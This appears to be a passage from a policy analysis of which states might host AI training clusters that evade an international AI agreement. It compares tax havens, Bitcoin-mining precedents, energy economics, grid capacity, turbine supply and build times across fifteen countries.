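| Anguilla: residency by investment, 2025 | EC$0.13 million | 0.02% of recurrent revenue |
| Anguilla: ship registration, 2025 | none | 0% |
| Cayman Islands: offshore financial fees, 2020 | – | 33% of tax revenue |

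Fees from Anguilla's special economic zone came to EC$941, or about US$350. The power to make law is evidently worth only what foreigners will pay for a particular law, and Anguilla was lucky that its internet domain, .ai, became valuable. Laffitte's figure for the Cayman Islands shows that a small state can also build a large income deliberately, from many small fees.

Ship registries and citizenship sales work similarly. An open registry lets a foreign owner sail under the country's flag for a fee and follow its rules on taxes and crews. A citizenship program grants a passport in return for a donation or investment. Both depend on other governments to admit the passport holders and let the ships into port. Anguilla's sale of .ai addresses depends less on their cooperation because the buyers aren't evading anything, so other governments have no reason to object. Anguilla's budget shows how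 large a sovereignty rent can become, but it is a poor guide to the risks of selling an escape from an AI agreement.

A host might earn $200 million a year from power and land at a 1 GW data center, which is close to Anguilla's entire recurrent revenue of US$208 million. But Anguilla, an island of 15,000 people, cannot power such a site. A country with a budget of $10 billion is more likely to have the power, and $200 million would be 2 percent of its budget.

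### From paper to machines

A training cluster's physical needs undermine the part of the theory that favors the very smallest states. In Laffitte's account, a tiny haven can earn as much as a larger one because its customers don't move real production there. A compute haven, however, can sell only as much capacity as it can power, so its income would depend on its electricity supply.

A ship is a large and expensive machine, but it can sail under the flag of a country it never visits. A data center has no equivalent to a flag of convenience, because the country where it stands controls its electricity and decides whether inspectors may enter. The developer's staff can work elsewhere, but the chips must be in the haven. Palan's separation of legal home from physical activity therefore applies to a cluster's users but not to the cluster itself.

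Granting permission would still cost the host almost nothing, but AI compute also needs electricity, which has other uses. If the grid has no spare capacity, a gigawatt for AI leaves less power for factories and homes. The same crowding-out discourages large countries from becoming tax havens. The state best suited to sell AI permission would then be one with spare power and a fairly small economy.

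An energy-rich state that sold permissive AI law would look quite different from a typical tax haven, which has few natural resources. Dainoff argues in *Outlaw Heaven* that tax havens turned to banking secrecy as a "virtual resource" because they lacked real ones. A state that already sells oil, gas or hydropower needs the money less. It may also be able to charge more. In standard theory, a small country gains nothing by taxing investors who can earn the same return elsewhere, but it can tax those who came for something only it has. Dharmapala and Hines found no sign that countries with more mineral and fuel wealth set higher corporate tax rates, so this advantage may be small in practice.

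A tax haven gives up revenue from its own companies, whereas a compute haven would risk the lawful AI investment it has or hopes to attract. A small country whose government has staked its future on AI therefore has more to lose than a much larger one that AI companies ignore. Ring-fencing would also be easier, because a government can exempt a single site from an AI rule without cutting anyone's taxes. For both reasons, population is a weaker predictor of which states would sell permissive AI law than of which become tax havens.

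Independence might matter more for hosting unregulated AI compute than it does for being a tax haven. Dharmapala and Hines found that dependent territories were, if anything, slightly less likely than sovereign states to be tax havens, and Laffitte found that former British colonies passed more offshore laws once they became independent. If Britain joined an AI agreement, it could probably hold its territories to the terms, which would leave unregulated hosting to independent states.

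Of the things a small state needs to sell permissive law, credible government is the one that most clearly also applies to hosting AI compute, where it is probably even more important. Someone who loses confidence in a trust registry can move the trust for a few hundred dollars in fees. The owner of a $44 billion data center could perhaps ship the servers out, but not the buildings or the grid connection, so the host could raise its charges once construction was finished. A developer would want strong assurances before building, and a state that became a haven by ignoring an international commitment might struggle to give them.

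Becoming a host for unregulated AI compute is also harder than becoming a tax haven. Laffitte notes that several Pacific tax havens copied their laws from other countries in the 1980s. A parliament could copy a permissive AI law just as easily, but the state would earn nothing from it without imported chips.

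## Why do energy-rich states want data centers even when little of the revenue stays local?

A host that sells only power and land makes about $200 million a year from a gigawatt of AI compute. That can still be a good deal if nobody else would have bought the electricity. Electricity needs a transmission line to reach a buyer, and gas needs a pipeline or a liquefaction plant that costs billions of dollars. A dam in a remote valley may have only one foreign customer, who can largely set the price. Oil companies flare (burn off) the gas that comes up with their oil if no pipeline can take it.

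Venezuela has both hydropower it can't deliver and gas it flares. El Sultán, Martinez and Farahani (2026), in *The State of Bitcoin Mining in Paraguay (2026)*, estimate that a grid bottleneck keeps about 7,500 MW of its hydropower from reaching paying customers. They put its flared gas at the equivalent of 344,000 barrels of oil a day, which by a rough conversion could fuel 7 to 11 GW of power plants. All three work for a company that sells services to Bitcoin miners, so they have some interest in high estimates.

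Data can leave a country by fiber-optic cable, so a data center next to the dam or the oil field lets the state export the power. The Gulf states have done something similar with aluminum, which takes a great deal of electricity to make. In *Exporting Fossil Fuels Through Cloud Computing*, Ammoun (2026) counts five Gulf smelters that made about 9 percent of the world's primary aluminum in 2024 and calls cloud storage "the Gulf's new aluminum".

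### What the gas for one gigawatt is worth

The case for compute is weaker when a country could export the fuel instead. A power station that supplies 1 GW all year generates 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. According to EIA's *Average Tested Heat Rates by Prime Mover and Energy Source*, American combined-cycle gas plants, which use their exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, needed an average of 7,548 British thermal units (Btu) of fuel per kilowatt-hour in 2024. At that rate, the station would burn about 66 million mmBtu (million Btu) a year, or roughly 1.3 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas (LNG). The most modern plants EIA describes would need about 61 million mmBtu, and simple gas turbines about 96 million.

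The value of that gas has changed sharply this year. Maritime Logistics Professional's *Asian Imports of LNG to Increase Despite Rising Costs* (2026) gives an Asian spot price of $10.40 per mmBtu in late February, just before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and $29.30 in mid-October. Prices have since eased but are still more than double their pre-war level, according to gCaptain's *Iran War to Create Lasting Risk Premium for LNG Flow, Vitol Says* (2026). The table subtracts an illustrative $4 per mmBtu for liquefying and shipping the gas.

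| LNG price per mmBtu | Gas for 1 GW, delivered to Asia | After liquefaction and shipping | Same, per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $10.40 (late February) | $0.69 billion | $0.42 billion | 4.8 cents |
| $20.80 (twice that) | $1.38 billion | $1.11 billion | 12.7 cents |
| $29.30 (mid-October) | $1.94 billion | $1.67 billion | 19.1 cents |

A 1 GW site on a large long-term contract might earn $12 billion a year, 17 times what the gas would have fetched in February and six times what it would have fetched in October. Those ratios overstate the advantage of compute because most of the $12 billion pays for chips. On Epoch AI's estimates, the site costs about $7.9 billion a year before electricity, which leaves $4.1 billion, more than twice the export value of the gas at October's price. Compute is the better use of the gas if the site's revenue averages at least about $8.3 billion a year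 at the February price, or $9.6 billion at the October price, plus the cost of the power station. A site that averaged $6 billion would lose money even if its fuel were free.

The state may see none of this gain. If it sells the electricity for 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the American price that Epoch AI assumes, it would take in about $730 million a year. At February's gas price, subtracting what the gas would have earned as exports would leave $310 million to build and run the power station. At twice February's price, the state would be $380 million worse off than if it had exported the gas, even before paying for the station. The developer could afford to pay much more for power, but the state has to negotiate that higher price.

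Qatar shows how quickly exportable gas can become stranded. It had about 19 percent of the LNG market, but it has been largely unable to ship since the war closed the Strait of Hormuz. The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026) reports that shipments to important buyers would stay suspended into early December, and that an attack in March damaged the country's main export plant. MarineLink's *LNG Prices Projected to Spike; European Stocks Dwindle* (2026) reports Shell's estimate that the war has removed 36 million tonnes of Qatari and Emirati LNG from the market this year, enough to run more than 25 GW of power plants. For now, selling that gas to a data center at almost any price would be better than leaving it in the ground. But a data center takes years to build, and it would be exposed to the same attacks.

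Long-run prices matter more for a decision like this, and traders disagree about them. At a conference covered by gCaptain, the head of Asian LNG trading at Vitol, a commodity trading company, said that buyers would keep paying extra for supply risk. *Gas Outlook Monthly* (Gas Outlook, 2026) suggests that a glut could return later this decade, which would make compute more attractive to exporters.

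### What happened when states sold power to Bitcoin miners

Several governments have already tried selling spare power to bitcoin miners, who run specialized machines that compete to solve numerical puzzles for newly issued coins. Mining needs little besides cheap electricity, and the machines are easy to ship. China's ban on mining in May 2021 created something close to a natural experiment, because a lot of computing suddenly had to relocate, as it might after a ban on large AI training runs.

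Many of the miners went to Kazakhstan. Its share of world mining rose from 8.8 percent in June 2021 to 18.1 percent later that year, according to Fortune (2021), and a government report predicted $1.5 billion in taxes over five years. The grid couldn't keep up with electricity demand, which usually grew by 1 or 2 percent a year but grew by 8 percent, or 1,000–1,200 MW, in 2021. The energy minister blamed mining for the increase. CoinDesk's *Kazakhstan’s Crypto Miners Face New Regulations After Contributing to Power Shortages* (2021) also reports a total blackout in Almaty, the largest city, that July.

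The minister said that nobody planned to cut off registered miners, who used over 600 MW, and that the problem was unregistered miners, who used another 340 MW (The Block's *Following energy shortage, Kazakhstan is reining in 2021's stampede of crypto miners*). But in January 2022 the authorities cut off all miners until the end of the month, according to a miner quoted in Forkast's *Kazakhstan cuts off power for crypto mining amid blackouts*. One mine owner told BNN Bloomberg (2021) that investors had already shipped their machines to Russia and the United States after weeks of power cuts. Blockworks' *Kazakhstan Government Regulations Threaten Bitcoin Mining Hotspot* describes a new levy of 0.23 cents per kilowatt-hour from 2022. On 600 MW, that would raise about $12 million a year, compared with the $300 million a year the government had hoped for from all taxes on mining.

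Ethiopia's state utility sold crypto miners what it called "stranded power" for foreign currency, according to Mariblock's *Ethiopia halts new crypto mining permits as power capacity reaches limit*. It earned $220 million from these sales in the year to mid-2025. At the flat rate of about 3.14 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would pay for 800 MW of continuous power, so the 600 MW figure in Cryptonewz's *As Bitcoin Mining Grows, 57 Million Ethiopians Remain in the Dark* is probably too low. In August 2025 the utility said mining had always been temporary and would be phased out (The Energy Mag's *Ethiopia Intends to Wind Down Bitcoin Mining Citing Grid Strain* (2025)).

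By November the utility had decided on three price increases that would roughly double the rate by July 2027 (Awol, 2025, *Ethiopia Flirts with a ‘Kazakhstan Moment’ as Bitcoin Miners Weigh Exit*). Miners became the utility's largest source of revenue in the next fiscal year, and then less water than usual reached the dams. In August 2026 the utility was delivering about 23 percent of the miners' contracted power, though it had agreed to deliver 98 percent (Yaregal, 2026, *Ethiopia Cuts Power Supply to Data Mining Firms by 75%, CEO Reveals*). The utility's chief executive refused to restore supply "while leaving our people in the dark".

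Paraguay has a steadier surplus because it owns half of the Itaipu dam and sells the power it doesn't use to Brazil at around cost. Crypto miners paid more than Brazil did. The state utility, ANDE, said in 2025 that miners were using just over 700 MW and that expanding to 1,000 MW would bring in about $240 million. An engineer quoted in Cryptonewz's *Bitcoin Mining Not Causing Any Energy Issues, Says Paraguay Power Provider* replied that ANDE had billed miners for only 255.5 MW in 2024. Since then, El Sultán and colleagues report, some miners' rates have doubled from the original 3 cents, and ANDE has begun to demand a deposit of three months' power costs. The miners' contracts end in December 2027. The government now prefers AI and offers it a stable 15-year tariff that excludes crypto mining, according to The Asunción Times' *AI Electricity Rates*.

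Bhutan did better than the other three, and its government owned the machines. Yusuf (2026), in *Gambling to develop*, cites an estimate that its state holding company had spent $539 million on mining by mid-2023, when it also signed a partnership to develop 600 MW. At the end of 2025 Bhutan held $1.3 billion in Bitcoin, in an economy of about $3 billion. It had sold $100 million of cryptocurrency in 2023 to raise civil servants' pay, and first-quarter resignations fell from nearly 1,900 to 500 a year later (SouthAsia's *Betting for Bitcoin* (2025)). Mining also suits Bhutan's hydropower, which produces a surplus in summer and too little in winter, when the country imports power from India. The head of the holding company told The World that coins mined in summer could in theory pay for electricity in winter (*A tiny Himalayan nation's big crypto gamble* (2025)). However, much of the gain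 presumably came from the rising price of Bitcoin, whereas AI chips lose value.

### Why an AI cluster is a different kind of tenant

An AI cluster costs far more per megawatt than a Bitcoin mine. Alps, an Italian mining company, spent about €40 million on 40 MW in Paraguay, or €1 million per megawatt. *Economics of a Megawatt of AI Data Center* (Wang, 2026) reports that the head of the data-center developer Crusoe puts an AI site at about $59 million per megawatt, including its power plant. When Paraguay changed its terms, Alps could look to Bolivia and Venezuela, but moving on would cost an AI developer much more.

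Interruptions are also much more expensive for AI sites than for miners. HIVE, the largest miner in Paraguay, reduces its load when ANDE asks. A 1 GW AI site that earns $12 billion a year loses about $33 million in revenue for every day without electricity. A training run can save its progress and resume later, so an outage would disrupt it less than a chatbot service, but the owner would still be paying for idle chips.

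AI developers therefore want firm power, which is available around the clock. Summer hydropower and night-time surpluses don't qualify unless the host adds storage or backup plants. Factories and households also want firm power, so it is less likely to go unused. Paraguay's surplus is an exception, but El Sultán and colleagues note that an AI site there would need better fiber connections and cooling that works when summer temperatures reach about 48°C.

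A geotechnology expert quoted in GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers* says AI training can happen almost anywhere, but answering users' prompts has to happen fairly near the users. A remote host would therefore be better placed to sell training, which is also what an AI agreement is most likely to restrict.

The mining cases give customers reason to doubt a host's promises. Kazakhstan and Ethiopia cut off paying customers when power ran short, even though those customers were Ethiopia's biggest source of revenue. Lokshin (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, using a trade model of 85 countries. Production costs for AI compute differ by only 12–20 percent between these countries, so doubts about regulation, finance or power contracts can cancel the advantage of cheap electricity. Most governments would also find it hard to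 defend keeping a foreign cluster running through a blackout, whatever the contract said.

### Diversification and sovereign AI

The Gulf's interest in AI seems to come more from its governments' desire for industries that will outlast oil than from spare power, since Gulf producers had ready buyers for their gas before the war. In October 2026 Peng Xiao, the head of the Emirati AI company G42, presented AI services as a possible export for the UAE. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) points out that G42 gave no revenue forecast and named no overseas customers in the announcement of its Abu Dhabi campus, and that the government has set no target for replacing energy exports with AI.

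Ammoun doubts that this would be diversification. Like the smelters, the data centers would turn cheap fossil energy into something easier to sell, while AI research would stay in countries with strong universities and academic freedom. Even if Ammoun is right, a government could reasonably want a second market for its gas, especially after this year.

This kind of export strategy encourages compliance. The UAE needs American chips, which it receives under strict security conditions, and foreign customers who are willing to be seen using its data centers. Middle East Institute analysts want Washington to designate the Gulf states as trusted AI allies and approve their chip purchases faster. Hosting even one training run that moved there to escape regulation would put the designation and faster approvals at risk.

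Other governments talk more about sovereign AI, meaning control over their own AI infrastructure or models. Computer Weekly's *AI’s next compute layer is likely to come from outside Silicon Valley* reports that Brazil has reserved 500 MW for a sovereign "AI factory" and that a government-backed Indian translation service has moved off foreign cloud providers. The desire for sovereign AI could lead a state to host data centers under lax rules. A government that wants its own powerful models may resent an agreement that limits them, and a developer looking for a haven could offer it a share of the cluster or a copy of the finished model. However, TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* estimates that Nvidia has 88 percent of the market for AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors. A state that broke with these suppliers would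 be unable to replace its machines.

### Jobs and the cost to households

Trinidad and Tobago signed data-center agreements with American companies in mid-2026, and the announcement promised more than 5,000 jobs. GZERO Media reports that critics immediately asked what the country would get for its electricity and water. Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally (2026) find in *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* that the usual deal in the United States brings little lasting local benefit, though they think competition for large sites is giving local governments more bargaining power.

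Hosts can gain more if a company trains people. Penguin, a mining company in Paraguay that is moving into AI, says its academy has produced thousands of graduates. A secretive tenant would have little reason to run an academy, and engineers who want international careers might avoid a site that other governments had condemned. Hosts that hope for skilled jobs therefore have another reason to favor compliance.

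The public may pay for a data center through its electricity bills. A former manager of ANDE, Paraguay's electricity utility, warned that the country's new AI tariff looks much lower than what industries with more jobs pay, which could mean hidden subsidies and worse service, according to MercoPress' *Paraguay courts AI data centers and green hydrogen with discounted power rates* (2026). ANDE workers held protests across the country. In Ethiopia, 57 million people have no electricity, partly because there are too few transmission lines, so closing the mines would not by itself connect them. Even so, a government that can be voted out has to consider how people without power will view a foreign cluster.

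### Protection by a great power

Hosting another country's AI compute might give that country a reason to defend the host. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, written just before the Iran war, argued that compute would tie Washington to the Gulf as oil once did. Qatar and the UAE had signed the Pax Silica Declaration, an American initiative on AI and supply chains. Signing it did not prevent the March attack on Qatar's gas plant, so any protection compute provides is far from complete.

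Smaller states can gain diplomatic attention in the same way. Paraguay's president announced an agreement with Taiwan for an AI investment that would use 1,000 MW, according to Biodiversidad LA, which criticizes the deal. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so closer ties could be worth more to Paraguay than the power sales.

A haven would have trouble getting this kind of protection. If the United States supported an AI agreement, it would have a reason to pressure any state hosting a cluster that broke the agreement. The host would need a different protector, probably a great power outside the agreement. CSIS considers China a viable alternative AI partner for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, although Chinese chips are less advanced. The two Gulf states have also proposed "digital embassies", in which a foreign company's servers remain under its home country's law. This would not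 help a developer whose home country had banned the training run.

Military ambition may be one reason to host with few rules, since a government that hoped to use a cluster for weapons or surveillance might be glad to keep inspectors out. The need for hard currency is a clearer reason. Ethiopia sold power to miners for dollars while much of its population had none, and Bolivia is courting miners because it is short of dollars. A government in that position can use money from any tenant, including one that no other country will take. It may also have no chip licenses or AI investment to lose, but a government with so little to lose is unlikely to have a gigawatt of firm power ready.

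## Which countries could physically host a gigawatt-scale training cluster?

Of the fifteen countries compared below, four could probably run a 1 GW training cluster on their existing grids: Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, the UAE and Norway. Nine more would first have to build power stations or other large electrical equipment. Bhutan and Nauru could not host one on their own. Many more places could host a smaller cluster, which would be enough to violate an AI agreement that set a low cap.

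### How much power a large site draws

According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data center is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, where the computing equipment draws 1,246 MW. The equipment at Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, draws 1,037 MW, and Stargate Abilene's draws 824 MW. Only two of the 99 sites Epoch tracks have over a gigawatt of computing equipment, and both are in the United States.

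Cooling and other equipment add 20–50 percent to the power that servers use, so a gigawatt of servers draws 1.2–1.5 GW from the grid, probably near the top of that range in a hot country. The comparison below assumes a site that draws 1 GW in total. At Epoch's typical ratio of 1.3 between total power and server power, that leaves about 770 MW for servers. For a gigawatt of servers, every share of national demand below would be about 1.3 times as large.

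Epoch finds that AI data centers typically use only 60–80 percent of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. A long training run keeps the chips busier than that, and the host must be able to supply the full load whatever the average use.

### Average demand, peak demand and spare power

A first test is to compare the cluster's power demand with a country's average demand, which is its yearly electricity use divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. Oman used 52.8 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average of 6.0 GW, so a 1 GW cluster would raise its average demand by 17 percent. The national figures here come from the energy think tank Ember, which released a dataset covering most of the world in *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026).

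Average demand can make a country look better supplied than it is. The UAE averaged about 20 GW in 2024, but its peak was about 34 GW, according to Mills, in *The Reach of the GCC’s Booming Renewables Sector Exceeds Grasp*, mostly because air conditioners run hardest in summer. A training cluster runs day and night, so it adds its whole load to the peak. The number that matters is spare firm power in the worst hour of the year:

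spare firm power = available capacity − demand − reserve for breakdowns

Kuwait passes the first screen, since 1 GW is only 9 percent of its average demand, but it has no spare firm power. The trade publication MEES reports that peak demand in May and June 2025 exceeded the country's available generating capacity. Imports from its neighbors, which averaged 851 MW in June, helped it avoid major power cuts. In winter Kuwait must have several gigawatts of idle plant. An evader willing to wait could perhaps train only from October to April, but it would earn nothing from the chips for the other five months.

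Countries that depend on dams are shortest of power when water runs low, as Ethiopia's bitcoin miners found this year. In 2021, growth in demand of about the size of the load tested here overloaded Kazakhstan's grid.

New plants can supply firm power without burning fuel. Mills describes an Abu Dhabi project that combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19 GWh of batteries to supply a steady 1 GW all year. Mills estimates the cost at around 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, comparable to gas power in the UAE. This could be the best option for a sunny state that can't get gas turbines, although it requires a lot of land and batteries.

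### The largest load a grid can lose

A grid has to match supply and demand from second to second. If a 1 GW site suddenly disconnects, power stations are producing 1 GW too much, so their generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises. If it rises too far, other equipment disconnects to avoid damage, and the failure can spread. Data centers often disconnect during brief voltage dips that other customers would barely notice.

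ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, found that the grid could lose at most 3,200 MW of demand at once and keep its frequency stable. It identified four groups of large loads, mainly computing sites, that could exceed this limit if they all ran at their approved capacity. In June 2026, ERCOT proposed that planners allow no single fault to disconnect more than 3,200 MW of demand (ERCOT, 2026). New rules also require large computing sites to stay connected through specified swings in voltage and frequency (ERCOT, 2026).

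Texas uses roughly as much electricity as Saudi Arabia, so the largest sudden loss of demand its grid can tolerate is about 6 percent of average demand. If the same percentage held elsewhere, a country would need an average demand of about 16 GW to safely connect a 1 GW site that might drop off all at once. Under that assumption, Oman could lose about 370 MW and Paraguay about 210 MW. This is a crude inference from one grid, since the true limit depends on the lowest demand of the year, the grid's controls and its links with neighbors. Norway's average demand is just under 16 GW, but it might still manage a 1 GW site because it shares a large grid with Sweden and Finland.

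A host can get around the limit with batteries that keep the site running through a voltage dip, or by dividing the site into blocks with separate connections, though separate connections don't always help. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) describes an incident in which about 60 data-center loads at 25–30 substations disconnected from a US grid together, although none was larger than 85 MW. The frequency rose only slightly, from 60 hertz to 60.047, presumably because the grid was so large. The same loss would have been much more dangerous in Paraguay.

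### Power lines, cooling, fiber and builders

Spare power is only useful if the host can deliver it to the site. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the wait for a large transformer, which changes electricity from one voltage to another, averages more than two years in North America and can reach five. Manufacturers build each one to order. A typical interstate power line in India takes 30–36 months, not counting delays from land disputes, and one South Korean line is eight years behind schedule. A government that controls its utility can put a favored tenant at the front of the queue, as the UAE does, but it can't make a foreign manufacturer deliver a transformer sooner.

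Cooling is less of an obstacle. The newest server racks use over 100 kilowatts each, about ten times as much as ordinary ones, so they need liquid coolant. According to Epoch AI, the site can get rid of the heat by evaporating water or by using chillers, which blow outside air over refrigerator coils and consume much less water. Chillers make desert sites possible, and in the Carnegie model, heat does little to reduce a site's value.

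Fiber links also rule out few countries. By Epoch's estimates, a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around 10 seconds to write a thousand words. An expert quoted by GZERO Media disagreed, saying that AI systems have to answer prompts fairly near their users. Training is even less sensitive to distance. A finished model with two trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers), stored at two bytes each, occupies 4 terabytes and could be sent abroad over a 10-gigabit-per-second line in under an hour. The host does need more than one cable to sell the model's services without interruption.

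A small host could bring in construction workers from abroad, as the Gulf states already do, if contractors were willing to work there.

### On-site gas and the queue for turbines

A developer can also burn gas at the site instead of using the grid, at least at first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that this can save a year or more, since American operators typically need one to two years to obtain the equipment. On-site gas power would suit gas producers such as Qatar, Turkmenistan and Brunei. The size of the national grid would hardly matter if the cluster never connected to it.

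The site would then have to provide its own backup. Suppose it ran on twenty 50 MW turbines, each out of service 5 percent of the time. On average one would be down, and occasionally three or four, so the owner would have to buy several spares and probably batteries as well. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think on-site gas works well for hundreds of megawatts but becomes difficult at gigawatt scale. Most operators use it only until a grid connection is ready, and a country with a small grid may never be able to provide an adequate connection.

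Large turbines are also hard to get. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy, control more than 70 percent of production, according to Energy Central's *AI-Driven Demand for Gas Turbines Risks a New Energy Crunch*. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports that GE Vernova had 53 GW of equipment on order in July and another 63 GW of reserved production slots. It expected to be producing 20 GW a year in the third quarter and 30 GW a year by 2030. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company was already taking reservations for delivery in 2031.

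Its competitors are nearly as busy. Jaffe (2026) puts the backlog at 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines. A Siemens Energy executive told S&P Global that the company had no free slots until fiscal 2028 and that slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. A state that decided today to build a large gas plant for a cluster might therefore wait three to five years for the turbines, unless it had already reserved some. Qatar is among the countries where GE Vernova signed new orders or reservations this year.

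Money is a smaller problem, because a new combined-cycle plant costs nearly $2,800 per kilowatt, or $2.8 billion for 1 GW, while a data center that draws 1 GW costs around $30 billion. A rich developer could pay well above the usual price to get large turbines sooner. It could also buy smaller turbines and piston engines, which have shorter waits.

The three big turbine manufacturers are based in the United States, Germany and Japan. If those countries supported an AI agreement, they could presumably restrict turbine sales to a haven as well as chip sales. Limits on turbines would be a weaker control than limits on chips, because turbines have many innocent uses and smaller manufacturers supply the rest of the market.

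### How long it takes to build

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate time to power for a 100 MW site at 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. For most of the other countries they studied, the estimate is two to three years. These times exclude early permitting and planning, and reaching full capacity takes about another year. The estimates are based on completed and announced projects and the researchers' judgment, and the UAE figure excludes any delay from the war.

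Build times also vary a lot within a country. Epoch AI found that construction took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach 1 GW of total power at a set of American sites. Those sites were all in the United States, so they had the world's most experienced builders and suppliers nearby. Among much smaller projects, the first 147 MW of Stargate Abilene took 13 months, while a 100 MW site in Mumbai opened six years after the company Colt bought the land.

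The UAE is the only likely host among the countries with a published estimate. The only figure for Malaysia is the typical wait for a grid connection, which is under three years. A gigawatt-scale cluster would probably take two to three years in a country that already has the power, and five or more in one that has to order large turbines first.

### Fifteen countries compared

The table applies these tests to a site that draws 1 GW all year. Demand figures are for 2024 or 2025. "New plant" includes power stations, large batteries and long transmission lines. The last two columns are judgments, since few countries publish their spare firm power.

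| Country | Average demand | 1 GW as a share | Main consideration | Could it host 1 GW? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 51.9 GW | 2% | Very large grid, still growing | Able now |
| Malaysia | 22.8 GW | 4% | Already hosts large AI sites | Able now |
| UAE | 20.2 GW | 5% | State utilities can give AI priority | Able now |
| Norway | 15.7 GW | 6% | Surplus hydropower | Able now |
| Kazakhstan | 14.4 GW | 7% | Ran short after an influx of miners | With new plant |
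| Kuwait | 10.6 GW | 9% | No spare power in summer | With new plant |
| Qatar | 6.4 GW | 16% | Plenty of gas, small grid | With new plant |
| Oman | 6.0 GW | 17% | Has gas, but demand is growing fast | With new plant |
| Ethiopia | 3.5 GW | 28% | Shortages when dams are low | With new plant |
| Paraguay | 3.4 GW | 30% | Surplus hydropower, small grid | With new plant |
| Turkmenistan | 2.7 GW | 36% | Plenty of gas, small grid | With new plant |
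| Iceland | 2.2 GW | 46% | Smelters use most of the power | With new plant |
| Bhutan | 1.4 GW | 70% | Imports power in winter | Unable alone |
| Brunei | 0.6 GW | 158% | Has gas, but needs a separate power system | With new plant |
| Nauru | 0.006 GW | about 175 times | No local fuel | Unable |

Saudi Arabia could absorb a 1 GW cluster most easily. According to MEES, its peak load rose by 3 percent to 77 GW in 2025, so the grid handled about 2 GW of extra peak demand that year. Malaysia is in the top group because of its record. Epoch already tracks two large AI sites there. Norway usually exports more electricity than it imports, so it could supply a cluster by exporting less.

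Gas is the main fuel for power stations in Qatar and Oman, as the IEA notes, and either could probably build a gas plant for a cluster once it had turbines. Both can also draw on the Gulf's shared grid, which MEES credits with letting states with excess capacity help those worst hit by this year's conflict. But Mills calculates that the grid's capacity is barely 2 percent of the region's peak demand, so it is better suited to emergencies than to powering a cluster for years.

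Turkmenistan has far more gas than it can easily sell, and its government faces little public opposition, so it could force through a project that voters elsewhere would stop. It would still need turbines, builders and a reliable international internet connection. Brunei could in principle build a dedicated power system for the cluster, larger than the one serving the rest of the country.

Paraguay is the small hydropower state closest to being able to host a gigawatt-scale cluster. It has enough surplus electricity, but its grid could not safely lose 1 GW at once. Iceland could free up the power by closing aluminum smelters, but this would greatly reduce its exports. Bhutan relies on Indian electricity in winter, so India could shut down a cluster there in those months by withholding that supply.

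Classic tax havens are poor candidates for hosting a gigawatt-scale cluster. The Cayman Islands average about 81 MW of electricity, a twelfth of what the cluster would need. To power one, Nauru would have to import about 1.3 million tonnes of liquefied natural gas a year, or more than 100 tonnes per resident.

The four countries that could host a cluster soonest are all middle-income or rich, and three of them already have lawful AI projects that hosting an unregulated cluster would put at risk. A poorer state would usually need years to build new power plants first, which would give other governments time to notice and respond.

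### Could the UAE campus use a quarter of the country's power?

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a planned 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with a first phase of 1 GW (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

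This is correct if the campus runs at full capacity. Five gigawatts for 8,760 hours is 43.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year. EIA (2026) puts the country's 2024 generation at 169 billion, so the campus would use the equivalent of 26 percent, or 25 percent of Ember's slightly higher demand figure. At the average use that Epoch observes, 60–80 percent of capacity, the campus would need 16–21 percent. Cooling and other overhead would raise the full-capacity figure to about a third if the 5 GW covered only the servers. By all but the lowest of these measures, the campus would use most or all of what the UAE's nuclear plants produce, which was 39 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024.

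Most of the campus is still only planned. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the builder, Khazna, has finished two buildings for the first 200 MW and is now commissioning them. Those 200 MW are 4 percent of the planned total. If the chips start running by March 2027, the project will have matched Carnegie's 22 months.

### Would a smaller cluster be enough?

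A developer evading regulation may not need a gigawatt. The total computation in a training run is the chips' combined peak speed, times the fraction of that speed they achieve in practice, times the length of the run, so a cluster one tenth the size can do the same run in ten times as long.

Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1,475,000 H100s on 1,246 MW, or about 1,180 H100s per megawatt of server power. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40 percent of that, a cluster with 100 MW of servers performs about 4 × 10²⁴ operations a day. The table shows how long different clusters would take, on the same assumptions, to reach 10²⁶ operations (the level at which regulators had begun to apply extra scrutiny), to repeat the training of xAI's Grok 4 (about 5 × 10²⁶ by Epoch's estimate) and to complete the largest run Belfield projected for 2030 (2 × 10²⁹).

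| Power for servers | 10²⁶ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 2 × 10²⁹ operations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 MW | 49 days | 8 months | 268 years |
| 100 MW | 24 days | 4 months | 134 years |
| 200 MW | 12 days | 2 months | 67 years |
| 1,000 MW | 2 days | 12 days | 13 years |

Older or slower chips would lengthen these times. New Carlisle, which runs on Amazon's own chips, has about a third less computing power per megawatt than Colossus 2.

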